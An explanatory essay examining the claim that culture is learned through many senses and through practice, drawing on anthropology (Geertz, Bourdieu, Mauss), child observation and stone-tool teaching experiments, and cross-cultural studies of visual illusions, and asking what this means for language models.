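# Culture as multimodal and experiential, and what this demands of computational models

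## What it means to say that culture is multimodal and experiential

Culture is the way of life that sets one group of people apart from another, including what its members eat, wear, sing and believe, and what they find rude or funny. Children and newcomers learn some of it by reading or being told, but they learn much more by watching other people, joining in and making mistakes. Researchers who call culture multimodal and experiential are referring to this second way of learning. A modality is a channel through which someone perceives or records something, such as sight, sound, touch, smell, movement or written text. To call culture multimodal is to claim that people express and learn it through several modalities, including language. Experiential knowledge is what a person gains by living through or practising something, rather than by hearing about it.

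Anthropologists have argued about these matters for decades. Computer scientists took them up because of language models, neural networks trained to predict text that now answer questions from people all over the world. Most of the leading models in 2026 have also learned from images, and many from sound. A vision-language model is a language model that takes pictures as input along with words. If people never write down much of their culture, a model trained mainly on writing may not learn that part. It is not obvious how much the model would miss, or whether photographs and recordings would supply it.

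### A meal and its recipe

Ceebu jën, also spelled thiebou dieune, is a Senegalese dish whose name means "rice with fish". A recipe lists the fish, the rice, the vegetables and the tomato that turns the rice red, and gives the order in which to cook them, but it leaves out many of the customs around the meal. The cook chooses the fish and vegetables to suit the importance of the occasion or her affection for the guest, according to TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology service. The bowl stays in the middle, and diners hold it with the left hand. They must not sit with one knee raised or let rice fall. They usually eat with their hands, though spoons and forks are common in Dakar's restaurants, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Senegal fish dish wins Unesco recognition* (2021). Mothers traditionally teach all this to their daughters.

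So a guest who knows the code can tell from the fish how highly the cook regards her, which she couldn't learn from the recipe alone.

The omission of table manners from recipes shows little about the limits of language, since TermCoord states the rule about the knee in one short sentence, and anyone who reads it knows the rule. It is harder to describe how firmly to press a mouthful of rice so that no grain drops, or how the pot smells just before the rice catches. A cook relies on such knowledge every day but may never have put it into words, or may be unable to. This knowledge is called tacit, and much of it is sensorimotor, which means that it concerns the senses and the movements of the body.

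Somebody who has sat round that bowl for twenty years can also predict which fish will please an aunt and which will seem like a slight, and can explain why everyone went quiet when a visitor put a knee up. A mental model is an internal picture of how some part of the world works, which a person uses to explain and predict. A worldview is the broader set of assumptions that link a group's mental models to one another, such as whether people are part of nature or separate from it.

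### Four claims in one sentence

In the position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) discuss what language models need to serve users from many cultures, including cultures new to the models. They list three properties of culture that any computational treatment has to respect: it splits into an enormous number of small groups, it changes over time, and it is experiential and multimodal. On the last property, they say that people acquire culture through different forms, which gives people from different cultures different mental models and "worldviews". They conclude that any computational framework must take this multimodality into account.

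They do not develop the point further. Their main argument relies on a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable, and their one experiment puts written English questions to a language model. In their limitations section, they say they confine the discussion "primarily to text" for lack of space. They list how to model people's experiential knowledge, from text or anything else, as an open question. They call it extremely challenging and think it will require methods from psychology, ethnography and the study of how people use computers.

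The claim is a premise of the paper, then, and Saha and colleagues support it with citations instead of an argument. That is normal in a position paper. But the sentence runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. People express their culture in many modalities.
2. People learn their culture through those modalities, and not just through words.
3. Because they learn it this way, different groups come to think differently.
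4. A model that is to represent a culture therefore needs more than text.

People express culture in food, dress, music and gesture, as any wedding shows. Researchers can study how people learn it by watching children and apprentices. A learner who acquired a skill that nobody had explained would be evidence of learning through experience. Stronger evidence would be a learner who received a full explanation and still could not perform the skill.

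Testing whether groups then think differently requires comparing them on the same task and ruling out schooling, wealth and language as the real cause of any difference. It also requires linking the difference to how people learned, which is the weakest part of the reasoning. People in most countries learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling and falling off, but nobody supposes that this leads them to think about balance differently from one country to the next. Two groups could also come to see the world differently through words alone, in sermons and schoolbooks.

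Ethnography cannot settle the claim about models. People may learn a custom with their hands but write about it so often that a model can learn it from text alone. Or a model trained on thousands of hours of film may still miss the point of what the people in the film are doing. Much of the dispute is over how much grounding a model needs, where grounding is the connection between a symbol and the perception or action that gives it meaning. Only tests of models and experiments in training them bear on this directly.

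### Sewell, Geertz and Bourdieu

Saha and colleagues cite *The Concept(s) of Culture*, an essay by the American historian William H. Sewell Jr., for the word "multimodal". The essay contains nothing about sensory channels. Sewell comes closest when he remarks that anyone who plays a practical joke or writes a poem works within existing "linguistic, visual, or ludic conventions" (ludic means related to play).

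Some scholars of culture treated it as an orderly, shared system of symbols and meanings. Others later treated it as practice, the things people do, which are full of conflict, power and change. Sewell argues that each view presupposes the other. A person can use a symbol to get something done only because it has a more or less settled meaning, which comes from its contrast with other symbols. The system exists only through people's successive acts of using, repeating and occasionally altering it. For example, a fine fish honours a guest because everyone eating knows the cook could have bought a poorer one, and this code survives only as long as cooks keep choosing fish by it. Sewell allows that people make meaning "in language or in some other form of symbols", and to that extent he supports the claim that they express culture outside words. He doesn't discuss what the senses contribute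 to learning or thought, so he can't be cited as support for claims about that.

Saha and colleagues cite the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for the view that culture is experiential, but his work also complicates the idea that video can supply the culture that text leaves out. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy does it to make fun of the second, and he may have rehearsed in front of a mirror. The movement is the same every time, so nobody could tell the cases apart from a film of the eyelids alone. The difference lies in a socially established code, and Geertz uses "thick description" to mean an account of the movement together with what it means under that code. A written sentence can convey that the movement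 was a wink, which this film cannot do even though it records every detail of the movement. Geertz also notes that most ethnography is in books and articles and rather little of it in films.

Geertz is harder to reconcile with the step from learning to thinking. "Culture is public because meaning is", he writes, and he attacks the anthropologist Ward Goodenough for locating culture in people's minds and hearts. His example is a Beethoven quartet, which most people would not identify with its score, the players' skill, or anybody's understanding of it. Geertz grants that playing the violin requires skills and knowledge, and denies only that the skills and knowledge are the playing. He thinks outsiders can't follow events in Morocco because they are unfamiliar with the world in which people's acts are signs. He assumes that cognition works much the same there as anywhere else.

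Researchers can accept all of this and still study mental models, as part of what people need in order to take part in a culture, but their findings support weaker conclusions about culture. On Geertz's terms, a psychologist who compares how two groups reason about fish has not shown whether the groups share a culture, even if the comparison finds a clear difference or none at all.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu comes closest to the experiential claim. His central term, habitus, refers to lasting dispositions to perceive, judge and act, which people form through practice. Wacquant (2016) explains in *A concise genealogy and anatomy of habitus* that these dispositions work below the level of consciousness and carry over from one area of life to another, so that a person's tastes in food, furniture and marriage partners are roughly consistent. Young children absorb a first layer from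 their families. Later layers come from places such as a school, a religious sect or a boxing gym; Wacquant learned to box to study the process. The anthropologist Philippe Descola (2013) writes that people acquire a habitus by imitating the behaviour and bodily techniques of those around them, and that they do not hold it in mind as a set of rules.

In *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, Bourdieu (1977) gives a reason to distrust written accounts of culture. He observes that scholars like to compare a culture to a map, which strangers need but natives do without. In gift exchange, for example, an outside observer sees a cycle of giving and giving back. In practice, the return gift has to come later and be different, because handing back an identical object at once amounts to refusing the first gift. The anthropologist's diagram of the cycle leaves out the delay, which is a large part of what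 makes the exchange a gift. Bourdieu thinks that works of art, too, always contain something that passes "from body to body" without being put into words or concepts.

Bourdieu's theory grew out of fieldwork and gives good reason to expect a gap between a practice and any description of it, but it does not measure that gap. Readers can learn from his writing that a return gift must be delayed. Bourdieu would say that people learn through practice how long to wait for a particular giver and gift, but his argument does not rule out that a large enough collection of stories about gifts could teach this too.

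Wacquant also points out that, contrary to a common misreading, a habitus need not be coherent or shared by a whole nation. It varies with class, sex, occupation and personal history, which is a problem for anyone hoping to assign one habitus to each culture. The uprooted Algerian peasants Bourdieu studied had a contradictory mix of inherited and colonial categories, and fitted into neither the village nor the city.

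### Country and language as stand-ins

Researchers cannot enter a way of life into a computer, so they use proxies, which are measurable labels that stand in for culture. Saha and colleagues, following an earlier survey, define culture as an intersection of demographic proxies, such as region, ethnicity, religion and age, with semantic proxies, which are 21 areas of meaning where cultural differences show up in language. Any combination of these proxies counts, and their examples include Indonesian males and dog lovers from Albuquerque.

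In practice, researchers usually label cultures by country or language, mainly because it is convenient. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park et al., 2025) reviews more than 300 papers. Much of the training text it describes comes from Wikipedia and archives of the public web, which developers can filter by language. Other projects start from opinion polls such as the World Values Survey, which pollsters conduct country by country. The collections in the review have labels such as Korean, Arabic, Basque, Ethiopian and Indonesian, which refer to different kinds of groups. Arabic is a language of more than twenty countries, Ethiopia has dozens of languages, and Basque speakers live on both sides of the border between France and Spain.

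The experiment by Saha and colleagues shows how coarsely a test can treat culture. They used 25 questions about life in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States to test whether a model becomes less certain when a question names no country, a property they call variational awareness. One question asks for the staple food, another which tools people usually eat with, and the model must answer in one word. If the question about tools were asked about Senegal, "hands" would be right for most family meals but wrong for many restaurant meals in Dakar. The recipe for ceebu jën also varies across the country, as TermCoord notes.

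Ceebu jën is also part of a dispute over who owns jollof rice, which Nigerians and Ghanaians cook and claim too. When UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, put ceebu jën on its heritage list in December 2021, The EastAfrican's *Jollof beef resolved?* suggested that the listing might settle the dispute. A dataset that lists the dish under Senegal records a contested claim as fact.

Sewell had warned against sorting culture by country in this way. He wrote that systems of meaning do not match national boundaries neatly, and that any nation contains many overlapping ones, most of them smaller or wider than the nation. He added that people who share a code need not agree on its value. Travel Noire's *These Black Contributions Were Added to UNESCO's Intangible Cultural Heritage List* quotes Senegal's ambassador to UNESCO, Souleymane Jules Diop, as saying that ceebu jën "symbolizes the place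 of women in our society". A daughter who would rather not spend her mornings cooking it can understand that symbol and still dislike it, and recording one answer per country would leave out her view.

The choice of proxy affects the evidence for several of the four claims. In a perception experiment, an average difference between two countries may come from schooling or city life, and an average similarity may hide two regions that differ sharply. A cultural benchmark uses a fixed set of questions to score what a model knows about one or more cultures. The label can be built into the answer key, so that a model loses marks for an answer that is true of half the population. Pawar and colleagues warn that dataset builders risk oversimplifying identities where they lack detailed material, mostly for cultures that already have little data. Saha and colleagues add that everybody belongs to many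 groups at once, so almost everybody belongs to at least one that the data barely covers. A model can therefore score well on a country while serving nearly all of its people badly in some respect.

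## How people pick up a culture by watching, doing and sensing

People learn to walk, swim and sit from those around them, and the way they do these things differs between societies. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss (1935) argued this in *Techniques of the body*, drawing on a lifetime of small observations, many from his time as a soldier in the First World War. The English troops he served with could not dig with French spades, so the armies had to change 8,000 spades whenever a division from one relieved a division from the other. Australian soldiers rested on flooded ground by sitting on their heels, while Mauss, who like most French adults could no longer squat, had to stand with his feet in the water. He had also learned to swallow water and spit it out as he swam, a habit he came to think stupid but could never break.

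Swimming teachers used to teach children to swim first and then to dive with their eyes shut. Later they got children used to opening their eyes under water before teaching them to swim. A change like this within one lifetime is too fast for heredity, so it must come from learning.

Mauss attributed much of this learning to what he called "prestigious imitation". People copy actions they have seen succeed when performed by someone they trust and who has some authority over them. He used the Latin word habitus for the resulting habits, decades before Bourdieu built a theory on it. His examples also include other ways of learning. Maori mothers drilled their daughters in a loose swing of the hips and pointed it out when a girl forgot. Mauss taught one little girl to spit by paying her four sous each time. Nobody in her father's family knew how to do it. As a corporal, he showed his men why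 they should march in step by forbidding it and sending them between two trees, where they trod on one another.

It is hard to tell from Mauss's anecdotes how much a person can learn by watching alone. In a New York hospital he noticed that the nurses had a particular walk, and eventually realised he had seen it at the cinema. Back in Paris he found French girls walking the same way, and concluded they had picked it up from American films. But when he watched Kabyle people, from northern Algeria, go downstairs in loose slippers and tried it himself, he could not work out how the slippers stayed on. Mauss measured none of this, and the girls in Paris may have changed their walk for some other reason, such as new shoes. His lecture is good evidence that bodily habits vary and that people learn them, but it does not show how much each way of learning contributes.

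In ordinary life, the ways of learning mix. A girl learning to make tortillas at home might first watch her mother pat out the dough, then copy the movement with a spare scrap, as both play and practice. She feels that the dough is too wet. Her mother may guide her practice by flattening the girl's palm with her own hand, or correct her by handing back a torn tortilla. She may also explain what went wrong, which is explicit teaching. By then the girl has seen, touched and smelled hundreds of tortillas, and neither of them could say which of these experiences taught her.

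### Watching a lesson meant for someone else

In a 2009 study, psychologists Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff tested how much children learn by watching when nobody is teaching them. An assistant taught one child to assemble a toy while a sibling waited nearby for a turn at a different toy. A week later, without warning, the researchers invited each child to build the toy the sibling had made and recorded how much help the child needed.

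The children came from three groups. According to *Attention Paid by Children of Rural Mapuche, Urban Mapuche and Non-Indigenous Chilean Backgrounds* (Muñoz and Alonqueo, 2024), traditional Mayan families in Guatemala averaged two years of school, a second group of Mayan families 12 years, and middle-class European American families almost 17. WHYY's *A lost secret* puts the first and last groups together at about 80 children aged 5 to 11. It reports that the traditional Mayan children paid sustained attention to the sibling's lesson about two-thirds of the time, twice as often as the American children. Some of the American children slouched or stared at the floor, and one boy pretended that a toy was a bomb. A week later, the traditional Mayan children also needed less help than the others.

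Rogoff explained in a discussion on the video showcase STEM for All (2016) that the Mayan children from highly schooled families paid an intermediate amount of attention. Since both Mayan groups share an ancestry, this suggests the difference comes from how families live. Rogoff calls the traditional pattern Learning by Observing and Pitching In. Adults include children in real work, so the children have a reason to watch what is going on around them. Teachers and highly schooled parents tend instead to tell children where to look.

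Attention also depends on motivation. WHYY describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Mike Esterman and Joe DeGutis told students they could leave a dull computer task sooner if they did well, and sustained attention rose by more than half. The American children may therefore have been able to follow the lesson but seen no reason to. This is consistent with Rogoff's explanation, because children who expect to help later do have a reason. But it means the study measures what children usually do, which may be much less than they can do.

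Muñoz and Alonqueo repeated the task in Chile with 102 children aged 9 to 11, using pairs of friends instead of siblings. The children were rural Mapuche (Chile's largest Indigenous people), Mapuche from the city of Temuco, or non-Indigenous children from Temuco. The waiting child had a wooden block with a crank to play with. Two coders who did not know the purpose of the research judged, for every five seconds of video, whether that child was watching the lesson. When the children came back a week later, the assistant pretended to read a book and gave help only in stages, from naming the next part to doing the step herself.

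They concluded that rural Mapuche families seem to encourage children to pay attention to other people's lessons much more than families in the other two groups do. The rural mothers had averaged 9.9 years of school and the non-Indigenous mothers 12.8, a far smaller gap than in the original study, so it is harder to attribute the whole difference to years of schooling. However, the rural schools taught several grades together, so children overheard lessons meant for others every day and may have got some of their practice at school rather than at home.

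Two conference papers from April 2026 follow this habit over time. Researchers returned to a Guatemalan Mayan town and repeated a procedure that an earlier team had filmed with the same 22 extended families 30 years before. A mother helped her toddler work nine unfamiliar objects while a child aged three to six was nearby, with no instruction to join in. *Change in Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Families* reports that the older child attended to what others were doing 61% of the time in the earlier generation and 52% in the current one, while time spent on the child's own activities rose from 21% to 31%. According to the companion paper, *Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Children*, the current children still attend to others much more than European American children did in the earlier research.

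The drop in attention is barely statistically significant, and 22 families is a small sample. But ancestry cannot explain the drop, because these are the same families. The town now has more schooling and smaller households, and changes in furniture may also matter. UC Santa Cruz (2024), reporting on related work by Rogoff, notes that Mayan families used to kneel together on a mat and now often sit on chairs and couches, which puts them further apart and seems to make working together harder. These changes happened together, so nobody can yet say which of them caused the drop in attention.

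Infants also pay attention to activity that nobody is directing at them, according to a 2026 paper by Kaplan, Monroy and Yu described in Pupil Labs' *Research Digest*. Most research on infant learning leaves out this situation and studies face-to-face play instead.

### Copying steps that do nothing

To learn manners, children have to copy actions that have no practical effect. A child eating ceebu jën who copied only the movements that bring rice to the mouth would never learn to hold the bowl with the left hand or keep both knees down. From about 18 months, children readily copy arbitrary and unnecessary actions, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. Other primates focus more on getting the result.

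Most of the early evidence came from Western children, who might have learned from their parents and teachers to copy whatever an adult shows them. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, compared children from a large industrialised city with children from remote Bushman communities in southern Africa. In the standard task, an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some steps that plainly do nothing, and researchers record whether the child over-imitates by repeating those steps. The two groups behaved alike. Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, in *Where Culture Takes Hold*, later tested children aged three to six, including 64 urban Australians and 64 Bushmen, and added a comparison with Aboriginal Australian children. According to the field review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, the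 hunter-gatherer children in this series of experiments over-imitated as often as preschoolers from Brisbane.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that all the non-Western groups in such studies had a long history of close contact with Western cultures. They gave a similar task to Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, in the Congo Basin rainforest, where Western influence was limited. Aka children between four and seven copied the useless steps far less than Ngandu children of the same age, and less than Aka adults. Even so, every group performed the useless steps more often than not.

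Over-imitation is very widespread, but the Aka result is a strong reason to doubt that people do it to the same degree everywhere. Two groups living side by side in the same forest differed, and Aka adults copied more than Aka children, which suggests that over-imitation isn't simply a childish reflex. We also can't tell from the puzzle box why a child repeats the useless step. The child may think it is necessary, want to please the adult, or take it for the proper way to do things. Only the last of these is much like learning a custom.

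### Learning from other children

An adult led the puzzle-box and toy experiments, but hunter-gatherer children do much of their learning from one another. The review *Where innovations flourish* describes a study of Hadza children in Tanzania and BaYaka children in the Republic of Congo, aged 3 to 18, learning to find and prepare food. About 75% of the teaching that researchers observed was between children. Adults were within sight or earshot 57 to 69% of the time, so the children were not teaching one another only because adults were absent.

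The review lists eleven peoples, from the San of southern Africa to the Batek of Malaysia, among whom researchers have reported children learning with and from other children. The skills include hunting, fishing, climbing trees, navigating, making tools and knowing medicinal plants. Play and practice overlap, since a child who climbs a tree for fun is also practising a skill adults use to get food. The review suggests that children who learn together like this may be better at finding new ways to make things, which strict copying would discourage.

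The Mayan children whom WHYY's reporter visited in Yucatán, Mexico, have a good deal of this freedom. The youngest of three sisters, aged four, was up a tree, and her mother said she could go to the shop alone for eggs or tomatoes. The eldest, aged 12, did the dishes without being asked. Their parents believe that children accomplish things only when they want to, so they mostly let the girls decide when to help. Children can't make that choice in a laboratory session that starts and ends when an adult says so.

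Field-workers also miss some learning. They can see and count teaching, but a child who is silently learning by watching looks much like one who is resting. The 75% figure is therefore a share of teaching, and doesn't measure how much children learn without it. Interviews can fill some of the gap. In *Children's daily activities and knowledge acquisition*, Gallois, Duda and colleagues (2015) interviewed 98 children of the Baka, a hunter-gatherer people in Cameroon, to study how taking part in hunting and gathering might affect what they know. But children can only report what they can put into words, which is a drawback when much of the knowledge is tacit.

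Fieldwork gives the best picture of where children learn and who they learn from, but it cannot show which modality they learn a skill through. A child digging up roots beside a cousin sees the stick, hears advice and feels the soil give way all at once. The sibling experiment has the same weakness, since the waiting child could hear the instructor as well as see her. To separate the modalities, researchers need an experiment in which they control what the teacher may do.

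### Making stone tools with and without words

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) reports such an experiment with 184 students at the University of St Andrews. The students learned to make Oldowan tools, the sharp flakes that early humans and their relatives struck from stones 2.5 million years ago. To make one, a person holds a lump of flint, called the core, and hits it near the edge with a hammerstone. The blow has to land in the right place, and the core has to have the right angle at that edge.

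The researchers arranged the students in chains of up to five or up to ten. An experimenter trained in the craft taught the first student, who taught the second, and so on. Each pupil had five minutes to learn and then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core. The conditions differed in what the tutor could do, and each added to what the previous one allowed. In the imitation condition, tutors earned money only for their own flakes, so that they would concentrate on their work and ignore the pupil. In the three teaching conditions, they earned extra if their pupils did well.

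The table gives the estimates by Morgan and colleagues for the first pupil in a chain.

| Condition | What the pupil had to learn from | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3 |
| Imitation or emulation | The sight of the tutor at work as well | 18.3 | 58% | 4 |
| Basic teaching | A tutor who could also slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the pupil's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6 |
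| Gestural teaching | Any gestures as well | 21.7 | 72% | 7 |
| Verbal teaching | Speech as well | 25.2 | 73% | 10 |

Watching a tutor who ignored the pupil brought no clear improvement over looking at the finished flakes on any of the six measures Morgan and colleagues used. They suspect that the blow is too fast for a beginner to see exactly where it lands or how the tutor has angled the core. Basics such as which stones to choose and roughly how hard to hit are easier to learn by watching.

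The share of usable flakes rose from 58% to 72% once the tutor was free to help, even without gestures or words. Adding gesture and speech barely changed that share. So much of the benefit came through sight and touch, as long as the tutor was paying attention to the pupil. Someone learning from a film could slow it down, but nobody would correct their grip, and the same is true of a machine that learns to imitate from recordings.

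Speech made a bigger difference to efficiency. Pupils whose tutors could talk got 10 usable flakes from every 100 hits, compared with 7 when tutors could only gesture and 3 when pupils had only the finished flakes to study (reverse engineering). The total quality of flakes was nearly double with speech what it was with reverse engineering, though the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 17.0 to 31.9 and 9.2 to 17.9 respectively. Transcripts show tutors explaining the angle of the core. Morgan and colleagues think that a name for the angle helps because it marks one part of the task as important and gives pupils something to tell the next person.

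The advantage disappeared as performance fell along the chains, and by the fifth pupil all five conditions gave similar results. Tutors further along the chain said less, and more of what they said was wrong. Advice about the angle of the core and the ridges that guide the force of the blow soon disappeared or became unreliable, while advice to strike near the edge survived longer. Pupils began teaching after one lesson and one core, so it is not surprising that they passed on little.

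Five minutes is very little time to learn a craft that takes years to master, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that with more time the gaps between conditions would first widen and would close, if at all, only after long practice, but they did not test this. The result may also depend on the task. They mention an earlier experiment in which simple ways of passing on a paper plane design worked well, perhaps because folding a plane is easy enough that teaching adds little. A silent observer could learn much more from months of practice alongside a skilled toolmaker than this experiment suggests. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reports that training in stone tool-making produces structural changes in the brain, which five minutes of watching is unlikely to produce.

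The design also doesn't test speech alone, which matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to learn a culture from words. Pupils in the verbal condition could still see the tutor's gestures and other hand movements, so the experiment measures only what speech adds to demonstration. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech alone by teaching one group without gestures. That group made worse tools than the groups taught with gestures alone or with both gestures and speech, and was less satisfied with the teaching.

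Spoken instruction can also convey a technique faster than learners develop the skill for it. Morgan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Putt, Woods and Franciscus, in which beginners learned a harder technique, working a stone on both sides. Those who had spoken instruction followed the instructor's technique more accurately than those who had only gestures, but they lacked the skill to carry it out well, and the two groups' tools were similar in shape, symmetry and quality.

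## Experiments on whether groups see, hear and smell differently

A Senegalese cook might take a pot of rice off the fire because she can smell that the bottom is about to burn, while a visitor beside her does nothing. Perhaps he can't smell it, or he was thinking about the fish instead. He may also have noticed the smell but had no word for it, or he may like burnt rice.

Two groups may differ in what they perceive, what they attend to, what they can easily name or what they like. For the claim that people who learn different cultures come to think differently, a difference in perception would matter more than one in attention or naming. People can look again when told to and can learn a word they lack, but they could not remove a difference in perception by trying. Groups that differ in culture usually also differ in schooling, in language and in how used they are to odd questions from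 strangers, and any of these can produce a difference in an experiment.

### Two equal lines

The longest dispute about perception concerns an illusion that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with an arrowhead at each end and the other with fins that splay outwards like the tail of an arrow. Most people who see the drawing in a textbook perceive the line with tails as longer, and still do after measuring both.

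The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers tested the illusion on Murray Island, in the Torres Strait, around 1900. Islanders adjusted a sliding panel until two lines looked equal. All of them saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults did. Cole and Scribner (1974) report that Rivers and his colleagues found the islanders' senses about as sharp as Europeans'. The researchers attributed the remarkable eyesight that travellers described to a habit of attending to small details, though they had no laboratory evidence for this.

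*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968), taken from the 1966 book of the same name, summarises a far larger study that followed in the middle of the century. Over six years, fieldworkers showed drawings of five illusions to 1,878 people in 14 places outside Europe and in the United States. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, people looked at 12 drawings in which the difference in length between the lines varied, and said which line was longer. Each person's score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. European and American samples scored significantly higher than the others. According to the sociologist Lisa Wade, American students judge the lines equal only when one is about a fifth longer, while the San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, seemed hardly to see the illusion.

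Segall and colleagues suggested that people who grow up among right-angled walls and furniture learn to see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as corners. A line with splayed fins looks like the far corner of a room, and a line with arrowheads looks like the near corner of a building seen from outside. When two lines form images of the same size on the retina, the visual system treats the one that seems farther away as longer. This explanation became known as the carpentered-world hypothesis. They also thought that experience with pictures drawn in perspective was a promising explanation.

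Segall and colleagues put most weight on an illusion for which the pattern was reversed. An upright line tends to look longer than a flat one of the same length, and many of the other samples were significantly more susceptible to this illusion than the Western ones. Segall and colleagues had expected people on open plains to be the most susceptible, because they often see long stretches of ground extending into the distance. The reversal makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to unfamiliarity with tests, since confusion alone would not explain why people were less susceptible to one illusion and more susceptible to another.

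Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) They compared the scores with the questionnaires on buildings and furniture that Segall's fieldworkers had filled in at each site. The table shows six of the samples.

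| Sample | People | Surroundings | Strength of the illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| San, Kalahari | 46 | Curved windbreaks | Among the three weakest |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | 95 | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
| Mine labourers near Johannesburg | 72 | Much of it of European origin | Among the three weakest |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | 162 | Almost perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
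| Zulu, South Africa | 100 | Mostly round huts, up to a quarter of houses rectangular | Slightly above average |
| Residents of Evanston, Illinois | 208 | A highly carpentered city | Strong |

The San and the Americans fit the carpentry explanation, but the other four samples don't. Segall and colleagues admitted in the book that the results for the miners and the Bété surprised them.

The data collection also had problems. Fieldworkers outside the West often relied on interpreters and could not be sure what people had understood. One admitted wanting to correct answers he had not expected. The team also excluded people whose answers looked confused or biased, in some samples more than half, and the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western samples with everyone included. Segall and colleagues state that an analysis of all 1,878 people gave "substantially identical" results. Both statements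 can be true, because the Zulu could score higher while an overall gap between Western and other samples remained. But the change in the Zulu score still matters, because the Zulu and the San are the two peoples in the study who should score low if carpentry is the cause.

Other studies from the last century also disagree. Using a better instrument, Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the forests of southern India. *A cross-cultural study of susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions* (Smith, 1970) compared four groups of 30 South Africans. Rural Xhosa saw the illusion more strongly than urban Xhosa and about as strongly as white students.

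Amir and Firestone's other evidence comes from observers who have had little or no chance to learn from buildings:

- Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with tails when both were equal.
- Nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16 and blind since infancy with cataracts, all saw the illusion in every version of the drawing about two days after surgery.
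- Blindfolded people who traced raised versions of the drawing with a finger felt the illusion about as strongly as others saw it, and people blind from birth felt it just as strongly.

Laser scans of outdoor scenes suggest a possible reason. In images of grass, trees and slopes, lines with splayed ends tend to come from longer objects than lines with arrowheads do. This tendency was equally strong in scenes with buildings.

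Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist whose work made the carpentry story famous, and his colleagues replied to the cataract study in 2022. They called the sample tiny and the measure crude, and asked how much the children had seen before they went blind. Amir and Firestone answer that guessing would produce nine out of nine less than once in 500 tries, and that seeing shadows and moving shapes would not have taught the children about corners.

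This evidence is very strong against the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, but weaker against the idea that people's surroundings strengthen or weaken it. All nine children picked the same line, which shows that they see the illusion, but a forced choice between two lines can't show how strongly they see it, or whether ten years in a round hut would have changed that. The scans come closest to countering the second idea, since built scenes were no more biased than natural ones, but they measured scenes rather than people.

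Schooling could also explain any real variation. Reading changes some kinds of vision, including how people process mirror images and faces. However, a large controlled study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found no evidence that literacy affects whether people see visual illusions. If schooling does have an effect, it may come from other things people learn there, such as how to answer a question when the person asking already knows the answer.

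### Rectangles or circles

Most of the recent evidence on the other side comes from the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia whose traditional villages have round huts. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, Kroupin, Henrich and colleagues showed people the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern in which viewers can see either rectangles or circles. They asked people what they saw, and then whether they saw any other shapes. The percentages below come from blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) and do not all add up to 100 because of rounding.

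| First and second answers | United States and United Kingdom | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | Not reported | Under 2% |
| Rectangles, then circles | 17% | 13% | Under 3% |
| Circles, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Only circles | 0% | 19% | 48% |

Almost all the British and American participants saw rectangles first, while almost all the villagers saw circles first. One villager who saw circles said they were houses. Few experiments on culture and the mind find such a large difference. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that it may come from living among right angles.

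The town sample helps test this because its members live in Namibia but see more rectangles every day than the villagers do. Fewer of them saw only circles, but 86% still saw circles first, which puts them much closer to the villagers than to Londoners. If buildings are responsible, a few streets of them have little effect. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that researchers would need more evidence to attribute the difference to the shape of people's houses.

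It is also unclear whether this counts as a difference in perception. Both shapes are in the picture, so nobody is making a mistake, and about half the villagers found the rectangles when asked to look again. Amir and Firestone suggest that work on pictures with two readings may belong with work on attention. That seems right for people who found both shapes. It is less convincing for the 81% of Britons and Americans who never found the circles, although they might have with a hint.

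*Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, by the same group, has better evidence about perception. The experiments covered six illusions, according to Rogers (2025) in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*. In the café wall illusion, staggered dark and light tiles make parallel lines appear to slope. In another, smooth wavy lines look like zigzags. Most Himba villagers saw both sets of lines as they are. Attention doesn't explain this so easily, because a Londoner can stare straight at the parallel lines and still see them slope. However, the villagers' answers might differ because they understood the question in another way, and people who rarely look at printed patterns may approach them differently from people who have seen hundreds.

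Language may be less of an obstacle than researchers used to think, because the Himba appear to have words for geometric shapes. Several papers state that they have none, but Amir and Firestone found words for circle, square and triangle in a dictionary, and most of the Himba in a later study used such words, though the words may be new.

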